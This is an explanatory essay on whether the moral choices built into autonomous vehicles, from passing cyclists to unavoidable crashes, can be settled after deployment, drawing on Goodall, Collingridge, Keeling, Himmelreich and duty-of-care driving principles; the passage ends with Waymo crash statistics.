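# Can moral dilemmas in autonomous vehicles be resolved after deployment?

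## Which moral choices does the design of an autonomous vehicle contain?

An autonomous vehicle does all of the driving itself, at least in some conditions, without a human watching the road. Engineers call the hardware and software that do this the automated driving system, or ADS. The industry's usual scale, in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels. At Levels 0 to 2 a human still drives, with varying help, and from Level 3 upwards the ADS performs the whole driving task, including crash avoidance. A Level 3 car still needs a human who can take over when the system signals, a Level 4 car drives alone within set conditions, and a Level 5 car would have no such limits. *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021) starts from a rougher test, under which a vehicle is not autonomous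 if someone in the car or at a remote screen can take the blame for a driving mistake.

Designing an autonomous vehicle involves deciding in advance how it will behave in traffic, including who will bear the risk of a crash. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while a lorry approaches in the other lane, leaving limited room to pass. Passing close to the cyclist puts most of the danger on her, since the car may hit her if she swerves round a pothole. Passing further out reduces her risk but brings the passenger nearer to the lorry, whose driver risks very little either way. The car can also wait behind the cyclist, which delays the passenger and may tempt an impatient driver behind it to overtake more dangerously.

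People are almost never hurt, whichever path the car takes, but a large fleet repeats the manoeuvre many thousands of times. The transport researcher Goodall (2016) points out in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* that once software sets margins like these, any imbalance in crash risk leads to a matching increase in actual crashes.

Researchers already build answers to such scenes into their systems. The planner in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) stays behind a cyclist while dense traffic fills the opposite lane. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a paper on training driving models, gives a different decision for a market scene with a cyclist and pedestrians on the left: shift slightly to the right within the lane, pass slowly, and wait if anyone moves into the gap.

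### Four kinds of choice

A moral dilemma is a situation in which every available action harms, endangers or wrongs someone. The best-known dilemma for autonomous cars is whom to protect when a crash is unavoidable. In Goodall's example, a child runs into the road just before a tunnel. Braking alone will not save the child, and swerving into the tunnel entrance will kill the car's occupant. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff gave survey participants a similar choice between passengers and pedestrians in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. Simple rules give odd results in such cases. For example, a car that always minimised total injury would hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, and Goodall expects many people to find that unfair. Engineers and philosophers disagree about whether real cars ever face such stark choices.

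The cyclist and the lorry belong to everyday driving, where designers choose how to spread small risks. Lane position, the distance to a pedestrian and the gap to the vehicle in front all affect the chance of a crash. Goodall uses an example from a 2014 patent, in which a car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To keep total harm low, it moves slightly away from the truck and towards the small car. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, without either group having been asked.

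*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) shows in simulation that changing one software setting can move risk from some people to others. The researchers ran a planner through 683 scenes of turning, merging and motorway driving, setting it to count only the risk to the car itself, only the risk to others, or the average of both. At one T-junction, the car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle under the first setting, but stopped and let the vehicle pass under the other two. Compared with counting only the car's own risk, averaging raised the car's risk score by about 7 to 9% and cut each other road user's score by 8 to 22%. Counting only the risk to others did worst overall because it put so much risk on the car. These percentages need some caution because the simulated road users kept to their tracks whatever the car did, and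 the researchers set by hand how uncertain those road users were about the car's next move.

Designers must also decide when the car may break a traffic rule. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed 18 experts a car behind a cyclist who rides at half the car's speed. A solid double yellow line forbids crossing into the opposite lane, that lane is empty, and the passenger has a meeting to get to. Several experts thought the car should cross the line, arguing that lingering behind a cyclist puts stress on the rider, holds up traffic and may provoke risky behaviour in others. Only one, the sole participant with a legal background, said outright that the car should stay behind. Suryana and colleagues had asked what the car *would* do, so the opinions on what it *should* do were unprompted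 and came from only part of a small group. They show that specialists disagree about a very common situation, but they are weak evidence of how many hold each view.

Designers also make a moral choice when they decide what the car does after a crash or in an emergency. If the car has just knocked someone down, it can stop where it is, or it can clear the lane, which protects the traffic behind but may injure the person further. Holstein (2018), in *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars*, asks how the police could stop a self-driving car that is behaving dangerously, and whether a car should simply halt and wait when the rain is too heavy for its sensors. The software may also fail to recognise an attack near the vehicle. Holstein recommends that makers specify beforehand what the car does in situations it cannot handle.

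### How the software arrives at a path

An ADS repeats four steps, usually several times a second. Perception turns the signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning compares the available paths and selects one, and control turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration. The whole process relies on probabilities. In Goodall's example, the software might estimate a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead and a 70% chance that she will run into the road.

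Most of the recognisable moral choices are in the trajectory planner, the part that compares paths and picks one. It scores each path with a cost function, a formula that adds up weighted consequences the designers care about, such as danger, delay and discomfort. Tolksdorf and colleagues define risk as the expected severity of a collision, add it up over the seconds ahead, and use one weight to balance the total against the planner's other aims, such as progress. The car stays behind the cyclist if the weight on risk is high enough and passes if it is low.

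Perception has moral consequences too, though the engineers who build it may not think of them that way. Koopman's team tested a widely used vision system and found long stretches of slightly noisy video in which it failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. Nobody intended this, but whoever selects the training images affects which people run a higher risk of going undetected. Wheelchair users are an obvious concern because they seldom appear in randomly sampled data. Choosing hardware can also be a moral decision, and Holstein asks whether a manufacturer may fit a cheaper sensor if it makes accidents more likely.

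Some systems learn much of their driving from examples, so no engineer writes down how far from a cyclist the car should pass. Koopman warns that machine learning can weaken or lose explicit design intent, because the intent becomes implicit in what the system has learned. The passing distance then depends on which training examples and rewards people chose, and those people may never have discussed that distance.

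### From specification to the road

The development phase runs from the first specification to approval or release. Safety engineers traditionally draw it as a V. The team works down the left arm by breaking broad aims into system requirements, which are statements precise enough to check (such as "leave at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist"), and then into designs and code. It works up the right arm by testing the parts and then the whole car against those requirements and designs. Early on, the team also sets the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the ADS has to work. A company that keeps its cars off narrow country roads does not yet have to decide about the cyclist and the lorry there.

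Tests take place in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. The manufacturer gathers the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. In the European Union, an authority must then grant type approval, which certifies that the design meets the rules. A European Commission regulation (2022) sets out the procedure for fully automated vehicles. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

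A UN vehicle forum approved the first set of common international rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that they require audited safety management over the whole life of the system. Half of the package, the UN Regulation under which countries recognise each other's approvals, is still pending. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and only objections from more than a fifth of them would stop the Regulation.

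Deployment means releasing the vehicle for use on public roads without a test driver. In-service monitoring, the duty to collect and report data on how the cars behave, and software updates both begin then. The cars do not keep learning on their own between updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, retraining in regulated safety systems produces a new version, which has to pass validation and assessment again before a controlled release.

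The four kinds of moral choice enter this process at different points and through different hands.

| Moral choice | Main point of entry | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to protect in an unavoidable crash | Requirements and cost function, if anyone addresses it; otherwise a by-product of weights and training data | Designers, within any limits set by law |
| How to spread small risks | Sensor selection, training data, passing distances, planner weights | Designers, mostly |
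| When to break a traffic rule | Traffic law first, then requirements and planner | Lawmakers, then designers |
| What the car owes people after a crash or in an emergency | Requirements for failures and emergencies; operating procedures before and after deployment | Manufacturer and fleet operator, with regulators and police |

Designers appear in three of the four rows. Tolksdorf and colleagues likewise observe that designers currently do most of the balancing of safety, travel efficiency and ethics. The experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed wanted a wider division of labour, with lawmakers setting the legal limits and local communities shaping what counts as courteous driving, but a designer would still have to turn the result into software.

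### Reacting and deciding beforehand

Human drivers make hardly any of these choices in advance. Someone who swerves round a jaywalker accepts a little danger to protect a stranger, probably on instinct and without thinking of it as an ethical act. Goodall writes that in an autonomous vehicle, that instinct is replaced by software logic that a programmer may have written years before the crash. Suryana and colleagues add that drivers decide case by case, whereas an autonomous vehicle's trade-offs have to hold systematically across all vehicles.

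People can fairly expect more of a vehicle's designer than of a human driver. We forgive a panicking driver a bad swerve because she had half a second to react, whereas the designer had months, colleagues to consult and data to study, and will not be in the car. A bias too slight to notice in one driver becomes a policy that harms people when a whole fleet shares it. People can at least read and debate a policy, which they can't do with a reflex. A driver who has had a scare with a cyclist may leave more room the same afternoon, but automotive software may have to wait for a slow update, as Holstein notes.

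Whether the dilemmas in autonomous vehicles can be resolved after deployment is partly a question of timing. Manufacturers may have to fix these choices as requirements during development, or they may be able to leave some open and settle them once the cars are on the road and their effects are visible. It is also a question of who decides. Designers now make many of these choices by default. Quartz's *Should your driverless car kill you to save a child* argues that the car's users should decide instead, because a company that settles the tunnel case for its customers practises "paternalism by design". The cyclist, who is not a customer, has more reason to look to the legislature. Timing affects who decides, because if the choices must be fixed before release, someone must by then supply answers precise enough to test, whether or not society has agreed on them.

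## Why might it be too late to settle them after deployment?

The case for settling moral choices before release rests on what people can no longer control afterwards. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When a hazard appears, the car has to act without a human in the loop.
2. What the car does then follows from its design.
3. Nobody can step in during the event to change the outcome.
4. Once the cars are on the road, changing their design is slow, costly or resisted.
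5. Therefore, designers and lawmakers must fix the moral requirements during development.

### From the crash back to the design

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, defends the first three premises. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials recommends giving drivers travelling at 100 km/h 200 to 400 metres, or about seven to fourteen seconds, to notice something unusual and respond. That allows time for complicated manoeuvres such as lane changes, but a crash can develop much faster. More sensitive warnings would cause more false alarms, and drivers would probably learn to ignore the warnings. Goodall describes a study of ordinary cars fitted with sensors, in which a fast but safe swerve into a turning lane often looked just like a near crash in the data. The researchers had to check video of the drivers' faces for signs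 of alarm. Goodall concludes that the computer will probably stay in control during dangerous situations and crashes.

To show how the outcome depends on the design, Goodall imagines a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves no other vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, a moderate crash for both. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works if the bus swerves back but more probably ends in a severe crash for both. A simple planner would give each path X a score:

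$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Each x is a possible outcome of the path, P is the probability of that outcome and s is its severity. The car takes the path with the lowest score.

Goodall calls the severity function the most morally difficult part, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a severe crash counts as 10 for each vehicle in it, a moderate crash counts as 4, and the bus has a 90% chance of staying in the wrong lane. Adding up everyone's harm gives 10 for driving off the bridge, 8 for the head-on crash and 18 for squeezing past, so the car hits the bus. If the designer counts only harm to people outside the car, driving off the bridge scores 0, so the car does that and sacrifices its passengers.

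Some writers doubt that a car's behaviour follows so directly from its design. *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to* (2019) objects that hard-wiring ethical principles contradicts the idea of a machine that makes its own informed decisions. A car with a fixed rule against hitting a pedestrian would have to obey it even if the only alternative were to run over ten children. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* expects cars to use a mathematical model for choosing under uncertainty, which does not match the assumptions of the classic dilemmas.

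Despite both objections, a vehicle's actions still depend on its design. Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) allows for explicit instructions, machine learning or a mixture of the two, and developers build all of these. *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to* acknowledges that how far a machine may adapt its own ethical reasoning is a design question. But a design can produce behaviour that nobody chose, such as a passing distance that the software learned from examples.

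The argument has a bigger gap. Its first three premises show only that the car's response must be settled before the crash. A car sold in 2026 may not crash until 2031, which gives the manufacturer five years to change the software. The conclusion that the response must be settled before release therefore depends on the fourth premise, that later changes are slow, costly or resisted.

*Ethics and Self-driving Cars* (Santoni de Sio, 2016), a white paper commissioned by a Dutch government agency, relies on that premise. It recommends that engineers, philosophers and policymakers work together from the early stages of design, "when design options are still open", so that moral considerations become design requirements and do not merely fuel debate after the fact.

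Holstein gives the more technical reason that changing a single line of code might mean repeating the safety testing. By one estimate, autonomous vehicles would have to drive about 11 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that they fail less often than human drivers, which would take a fleet of 10,000 cars 22 years if each drove 50,000 miles a year. But a standard that strict would also block the first release, so it doesn't show that waiting makes moral choices harder to settle.

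*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that acting early on limited information may prevent harm that can no longer be stopped once more is known. Its example is a flaw in a widely used stock-trading tool, where losses can spread through a market before regulators react. A badly chosen passing distance, however, causes harm one crash at a time, which leaves more opportunity to notice and correct it.

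### Four ways of losing control

Whether it is too late after deployment depends on what people can no longer control. In a single crash, they have almost no control. Holstein discusses an emergency button for passengers, but notes that it would make them responsible for pressing or not pressing it in every situation. Someone reading a newspaper could not make that decision in the second before an impact. Slower dilemmas leave more room for a human to intervene. If the car has already hit someone and stopped, a remote supervisor might have time to decide whether it should move out of the lane. The argument for settling dilemmas before deployment is therefore strongest for split-second events, but even those only have to be settled before the event occurs.

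Software updates and recalls can still change the behaviour of a whole fleet already on the road. How quickly they reach those cars, and who can require them, are questions of fact. Holstein observes that a car is most secure against attack when it has no network connection, but that it would be unethical to hold back an update that fixes a danger to life. Hardware is harder to change than software, and if a camera cannot detect a cyclist at dusk, changing the planner's weights will do little to protect the cyclist. Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2021) ask in *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars* how long cars should stay in use once their safety technology has fallen behind.

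People can also lose control over the habits and institutions that grow up around a technology. Intelligent Transport's *Warning* uses the conventional car as a precedent, since rich countries now find it very hard to reduce their dependence on it. *Technology assessment and the governance of automated vehicles* (Schippl, 2024) describes how this could happen again. Comfortable private autonomous cars could draw passengers away from buses and trains, leading operators to cut services, which would drive away more passengers. Shared autonomous shuttles could have the opposite effect by extending public transport, especially in rural areas.

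These are good reasons for early transport policy, but rules about cyclists or unavoidable crashes would not stop a bus network from declining. Stilgoe and Mladenović (2022), in *The politics of autonomous vehicles*, complain that science, engineering and "narrow questions of ethics" have dominated the discussion. Habits could still matter for the moral choices programmed into the car. For example, if pedestrians come to expect driverless cars to always stop for them, an update that made the cars yield less often could be dangerous.

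Finally, society may lose track of who is responsible. Mladenović, Stead and colleagues (2020), in *Governance cultures and sociotechnical imaginaries of self-driving vehicle technology*, describe a "problem of many hands", in which responsibility is spread across the governments, companies and individuals that shape the technology. Santoni de Sio worries about "responsibility gaps" in criminal law and the law of compensation. To address them, the white paper proposes "meaningful human control", a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio thinks that a partly automated or supervised car can preserve such control, but that full automation may make this difficult with the technology and law of 2016.

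A legislature can change who pays for a crash without touching any car's software, so liability can still be settled after deployment. But if a car injures a cyclist before the law changes, she may find that nobody is clearly liable. That is a reason to have liability rules ready at release, as Santoni de Sio recommends, but it does not show that designers must also have settled how much risk she should bear.

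### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known account of why late changes are difficult comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can change the technology. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows enough to justify it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

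Collingridge's own example, retold in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), was the motor car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen the effects on air quality or social life. By 1980 the damage was obvious, but other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing many other things too.

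The dilemma only partly supports setting moral requirements during development, because that is also when designers know least about what to require. A team that specifies a passing distance can study crashes between human drivers and cyclists, but it cannot yet observe how cyclists will ride among thousands of cars that all keep the same distance. If the requirement is wrong and hard to change, setting it early has made things worse.

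Collingridge, following the philosopher Karl Popper, thought that people should assume they will make mistakes and choose options that are easy to correct, rather than expect better forecasting to solve the problem. As Croy quotes him, a decision is easy to correct when "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and costs little to put right. Genus and Stirling list some of the book's practical advice: keeping several technical options open, preferring low fixed costs when the cost of a remedy is unknown, and continuing to monitor technologies already in use. Collingridge also identified obstacles to correction. Competition can narrow the range of options, experts may defend the technology they favour, and mistakes are slow to correct in large projects with long lead times and specialised infrastructure.

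An autonomous fleet fits this advice only partly. A weight in the cost function is easy to change, and a company can start with a few cars in one city. But a large fleet that shares its software makes mistakes on the scale of a single very large installation. A mistake left for later correction should also do little harm, but a death is a serious harm that no update can undo. Relying on later correction is therefore much easier to defend for a passing distance that is slightly too large than for one that is slightly too small.

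Croy criticises the remedy on different grounds. Making a technology correctable costs money, and in its early days nobody can tell how much correction it will need. A car maker could fit spare computing power and extra sensors to allow for later changes. But to decide how much to add, it has to predict which mistakes are likely and how serious they will be, which Collingridge had said was impossible.

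Croy's solution is to treat prediction as a matter of degree. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the motor car in 1908. The same is true of an autonomous car today, at least for familiar dangers such as passing a cyclist too closely. Designers therefore have no excuse for leaving those dangers until later.

### How scholars apply it to autonomous vehicles

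Mladenović and colleagues write that self-driving vehicles face a "classic Collingridge double-bind dilemma". They examined policy documents that Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom published between 2013 and 2019, and found that all three governments favoured automation and expected it to contribute to economic growth. The researchers warn against technological determinism, the belief that the technology will develop in a certain way and society has to adapt. Governments that hold this belief may resist changes even when engineers could make them.

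*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), which uses autonomous vehicles as one of its examples, suggests that regulators can stay flexible and adapt quickly as they learn, or that researchers can try to predict early which futures a technology may lead to and which rules people would accept in them. The "pacing problem" makes flexible regulation difficult. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes this problem as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. For example, a car maker may be able to revise its software long before a legislature agrees on what the revision should achieve.

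In *An approach for prioritizing types of TA-knowledge for long-term governance of mobility* (2025), Schippl doubts that missing knowledge is the main difficulty, at least in Germany. Researchers already know roughly how autonomous vehicles could improve or damage the transport system, but Germans disagree about which kind of transport system they want. Schippl contrasts this with electric cars, for which expectations are much more uniform. Schippl is writing about transport policy, not crashes. But if people disagree in the same way about how to share risk between passengers and cyclists, neither more crash data after deployment nor a deadline during development will settle the question.

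It is more useful to consider knowledge and control separately, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends for technological risks in general. Designers should then settle some choices earlier than others. Tests before release can show which sensors miss people in poor light, and replacing sensors across a fleet would be expensive, so designers should choose them early. The effect of a passing distance on everyone's risk may become clear only after millions of miles, but the manufacturer can change the distance in software. Designers can reasonably leave that choice open to revision, as long as they start with a cautious value.

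### Rules first, learning later

Goodall's 2014 paper proposes a compromise along these lines, in three phases that manufacturers would introduce as the technology allows. First, developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists agree on public rules that most people would accept. In Goodall's examples, property damage is preferable to injury, injury is preferable to death, and vulnerable road users get the most protection. If the rules don't separate two options, the car chooses using a numerical safety measure, which could start from the values used in medicine to choose transplant recipients. If the rules conflict or don't cover a case, the car brakes and tries to evade the collision.

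The second phase uses machine learning. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, trains on simulations and recordings of crashes and near-crashes. People score the possible actions as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real crash. The network handles situations that the agreed rules do not cover, but the rules still limit what it can do. Goodall compares this to parents enforcing boundaries while a child's moral judgement develops.

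In the third phase, the car explains its decisions in ordinary language. Engineers would extract readable rules from the neural network, a technique still at the research stage in 2014. These explanations are meant to make correction possible, because if nobody knows why a car behaved as it did, Goodall writes, there is "no way to fix the problem". The plan therefore requires some agreement before release and includes changes to the car's behaviour afterwards.

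The agreed rules may settle fewer dilemmas than they appear to. Suppose a car can spare a cyclist a broken arm only by exposing four passengers to a risk of death. The rule to protect vulnerable road users first favours the cyclist, but the rule to prefer injury to death favours the passengers. The car would fall back on braking and evading, and nobody would have weighed the two claims against each other. More detailed rules would cover more cases, but experts would find them harder to agree on. The public might also question the experts' authority. The Conversation's *Should your robot driver kill you to save a child's life* objects that letting designers pick the outcome assumes a single right answer for all similar situations.

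Goodall also acknowledges weaknesses in the learning phase. A network may learn what people do, such as pushing another car into oncoming traffic to save themselves, instead of what they think is right. A manufacturer could also hide a bias towards its own passengers inside the network, and outsiders might discover it only from long-term crash trends. Natural-language explanations would help, but some of the network's decisions can't be stated accurately as rules. So even if everyone agreed on the rules before release, some violations would become apparent only after people had been hurt.

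### Ethics at every stage

Holstein, Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic and Patrizio Pelliccione reject the idea of a single deadline. In 2018 they recommended considering ethics in every phase of software development, from requirements through testing to maintenance and later evolution. In their 2021 chapter, Holstein and colleagues still want the discussion to begin before self-driving cars enter regular traffic, but they expect it to continue afterwards as lawmakers, the public, researchers and industry share what they have learned.

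*Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione, 2021) adds the use and disposal of the technology to the list of stages, and argues that ethical principles and regulations should develop as the technology does. It gives the safety board at Waymo, a driverless-car company, as an example of a body that can keep such questions under review. The board brings together senior staff from safety, engineering and product development. The paper's recommendations are based on published guidelines, public seminars, and discussions with four academic experts and one practitioner, not on experiments.

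Their position fits the engineering better than a single deadline does, since a car's sensors, software and surroundings all change at different speeds. But it gives nobody a date by which to decide, so a manufacturer can avoid an argument by leaving each difficult choice to the next stage. Meanwhile, its cars are already passing cyclists at some distance, and the cyclists bear the risk without having agreed to take part in a trial.

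Manufacturers also have to prepare for later corrections. According to earlier research cited in *Ethical Assurance* (2021), developers struggle to identify the harms of their own systems before deployment, and afterwards it can be difficult or impossible to trace a new problem to its source. A crash report may show that a car hit a cyclist without showing whether the cause was the camera, the prediction of her path or the weight the software gave to her safety. A manufacturer that wants to change later how much room its cars leave when passing cyclists must therefore decide before release what data the cars will record, how many close passes will trigger a review, and who can order a change.

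## Do cars meet real moral dilemmas, or can good design avoid them?

If careful driving can keep a car out of moral dilemmas, its manufacturer only has to make it safe before release and doesn't have to decide how it should resolve them. Most of the dispute is about unavoidable-harm cases, in which a collision is certain and the car's actions can only change who is harmed. Philosophers call these trolley cases, after Philippa Foot's example of a runaway trolley that will kill five workmen unless its driver steers it onto a side track, where it will kill one.

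### The sceptics' case

Himmelreich (2018), a sceptic about trolley cases, nevertheless rejects the common objection that they are too rare to matter. *Never Mind the Trolley* argues that even rare events will happen to a fleet that drives far enough, and that the software will do something when they do. Goodall also expected automated vehicles to crash occasionally, even with every sensor and algorithm working.

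In a trolley case, the car can't avoid a collision but has enough control to choose whom to hit. Himmelreich's own suspicion is that these two conditions hardly ever occur together. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car at the mouth of a tunnel. If the car is slow or far away, it has time to choose, but hitting the tunnel wall might only injure the passenger, while the pedestrian might die. If the car is going fast enough for the wall to kill the passenger, it probably has too little control left to choose. Mechanical failure doesn't produce a clean choice either if, as Himmelreich assumes, faults tend to occur together, so that a car that can't brake will often be unable to steer properly.

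Himmelreich presents this only as a worry, since it depends on engineering facts. It also doesn't rule out every hard choice. The slow car still has to choose between breaking a passenger's ribs and killing a pedestrian. Himmelreich sets this case aside because it mixes the question of who should be hurt with the question of whether to minimise harm. That makes it a poor thought experiment, but it could still happen on a road. Hard choices can also arise when the passenger is in no danger. A car braking from 50 km/h could have enough grip to steer away from either of two pedestrians but not both, and could kill the one it hits.

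Himmelreich also argues in The Conversation that extreme situations such as trolley cases are "a distraction" from ordinary driving. A car approaching a pedestrian crossing with a blocked view should slow down, but engineers have to choose a speed. The right speed depends on whether another car is close behind and how many people are likely to be about at that hour. Engineers could program cars to copy human drivers, but the cars would then also copy drivers' tendency to discriminate by age, race and income when giving way to pedestrians.

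Governments also face choices about ordinary safety. If one manufacturer finds a safer way to approach crossings, regulators could ban cars that are less safe, make manufacturers share what they have learned, or let customers choose. Himmelreich expects the last option to be the least safe, because people buy cars for many reasons besides safety. But a ban restricts economic freedom, and sharing data may put users' privacy and manufacturers' intellectual property at risk.

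So even a leading sceptic about trolley cases thinks that cars raise moral questions, and these questions come up on every trip. Krügel and Uhl (2022) likewise argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that a simple rule such as "hitting the brakes" does not avoid the question of how to share risk in regular traffic. A car that brakes hard whenever a situation is unclear shifts some of the risk to whoever is driving behind it.

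### Keeling's reply

The philosopher Geoff Keeling defends trolley cases even on the assumption that no car will ever meet one. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, sets out the sceptics' reasoning as follows:

1. Trolley cases are relevant to what morality requires when someone must be harmed and the car has to choose how to distribute the harm.
2. Autonomous vehicles will not encounter such dilemmas.
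3. Therefore, trolley cases are irrelevant to which values designers should build into the car.

The usual reply to the claim that cars will never encounter moral dilemmas is to give counterexamples, such as Goodall's bus veering into the car's lane on a bridge. Keeling accepts the claim for the sake of argument, but points out that it doesn't show that dilemmas are irrelevant to design. That conclusion also requires the premise that a type of case matters to design only if cars will actually meet it.

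Keeling thinks this missing premise is false, and compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing kinetic energy. No such gas exists, but the law still predicts fairly well how many real gases behave. In the same way, an imaginary case can isolate a feature that makes an action right or wrong, and real actions may share that feature.

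In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement in front of an autonomous car. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the crowd and kill the pedestrians. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but save the pedestrians. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, although more people will die. If that is right, avoiding harm can't be the only thing that matters, and designers should consider whether a car kills people or lets them die. Designers can learn this from the example even if they never expect a car to face it.

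Critics object that trolley cases assume the car knows what will happen, whereas real driving involves risk. Keeling replies with the standard theory of choice under risk, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, as Goodall's formula for scoring paths does. Trolley cases help only with the values, not the probabilities, but a designer needs those values whether or not the outcome is certain.

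Keeling refutes the claim that trolley cases are irrelevant because they never happen, but is less successful at showing how much designers can learn from them. Physicists can measure real gases to find where the ideal gas law stops being accurate, but nobody has a comparable way to check when a verdict about a skidding motorcyclist stops applying. Himmelreich notes that small changes to a case, such as making a different person responsible for the danger, may alter what we think is right.

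Risk is also harder to handle than the formula suggests. Suppose trolley cases show that killing is worse than letting die. Whenever a car passes a cyclist, it has a tiny chance of killing her. If even a tiny chance counted as a forbidden killing, the car could never pass anyone. Killing could instead get a larger negative value, but then somebody has to decide how much larger, and that can't be determined from Foot's example of the workmen on the track.

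Some philosophers have used trolley cases to write instructions for crashes. Derek Leben's algorithm, for example, compares everyone's chances of survival and picks the action that gives the worst-placed person the best chance. Keeling agrees with the engineers that cars can't follow such instructions, because they won't reliably know how many people are involved or how likely each is to survive, and because much driving software learns its behaviour instead of following explicit rules. Keeling thinks trolley cases should instead inform discussions between engineers, philosophers and others during design. Those discussions can continue after release, so Keeling's reply gives designers a reason to think about trolley cases but doesn't show that they must settle them by a particular time.

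### Treating emergencies as conflicts of duty

Engineers at Ford and Stanford University have proposed a way to handle emergencies without comparing the value of people's lives. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the project began with Ford's policy of always following the law and the question of whether it applied to automated driving. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm other road users. They treat a hard case as a conflict between duties to different people, or between a duty to someone and a traffic rule. Their principles, in order of priority, are:

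- The car must keep its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- It may break a traffic rule to avoid or lessen an imminent collision if no lawful action would work, obeying the rule would do more harm, and nobody else is put in danger.
- Otherwise, it obeys every explicit traffic rule.
- Where a rule calls for judgement, it may choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is reasonable.

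Drivers may break traffic rules under the legal defence of necessity, which excuses them if they had no other reasonable way to avoid a greater harm. The judge in a Californian case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

D'Amato and colleagues turn the principles into software by drawing boundaries around the car. The inner one marks a collision, with a small margin for sensor error. A wider one marks the minimum distance that satisfies the duty of care. This distance varies with speed, road surface and whether the other party is a pedestrian or a vehicle. The trajectory planner computes paths about ten seconds ahead and rejects any in which the car would deliberately bring someone new inside the wider boundary.

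Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane on a two-lane street with a solid centre line. Nobody is in danger, so necessity can't justify crossing the line. If the local code forbids crossing without exception, the car waits. If the code allows crossing to get past an obstruction, the developer may count a double-parked van as one. The planner then checks the other lane, and if an oncoming cyclist would end up too close, the car lets her pass before it pulls out.

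Suppose a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road and braking alone won't save him. If the other lane is empty, the car may swerve across the line, even where the traffic code forbids it, provided it can return to its lane afterwards. If another car is approaching, it must stay in its lane and brake fully, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

The principles give definite answers to several trolley cases. Under them, the car may not ram Keeling's motorcyclist to save others, because that would breach its duty to him. It also may not drive off Goodall's bridge, because an evasive path has to end in a safe state. But if two pedestrians step out together, the principles don't rank one above the other, and call only for braking and steering to lessen the collision.

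They also involve a moral choice that some people would dispute. D'Amato and colleagues treat any collision as harm, however minor, so a car would have to run over a pedestrian rather than scrape an approaching lorry whose driver would hardly notice. This protects people who had nothing to do with the original danger and avoids relying on predictions of injury that cars could not make accurately in 2022. Someone who cares more about saving lives would still object and might want the rule changed.

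D'Amato and colleagues are too optimistic in leaving the rest to engineers, with "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate". A duty-of-care boundary that is too wide makes the car obstruct traffic and lose escape routes in an emergency, while one that is too narrow puts people outside the car at more risk. Courts give some guidance. In Texas, for example, a driver may leave the lane slightly to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist. But few traffic cases reach an appeal court, and each ruling binds only one state, so developers still have to choose many of the distances themselves.

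### What crash rates show

Driverless fleets now provide evidence about how often cars have crashes that injure or kill people. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It says they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death (about three, compared with an expected 58). Seven crashes injured pedestrians and nine injured cyclists, compared with an expected 93 and 65.

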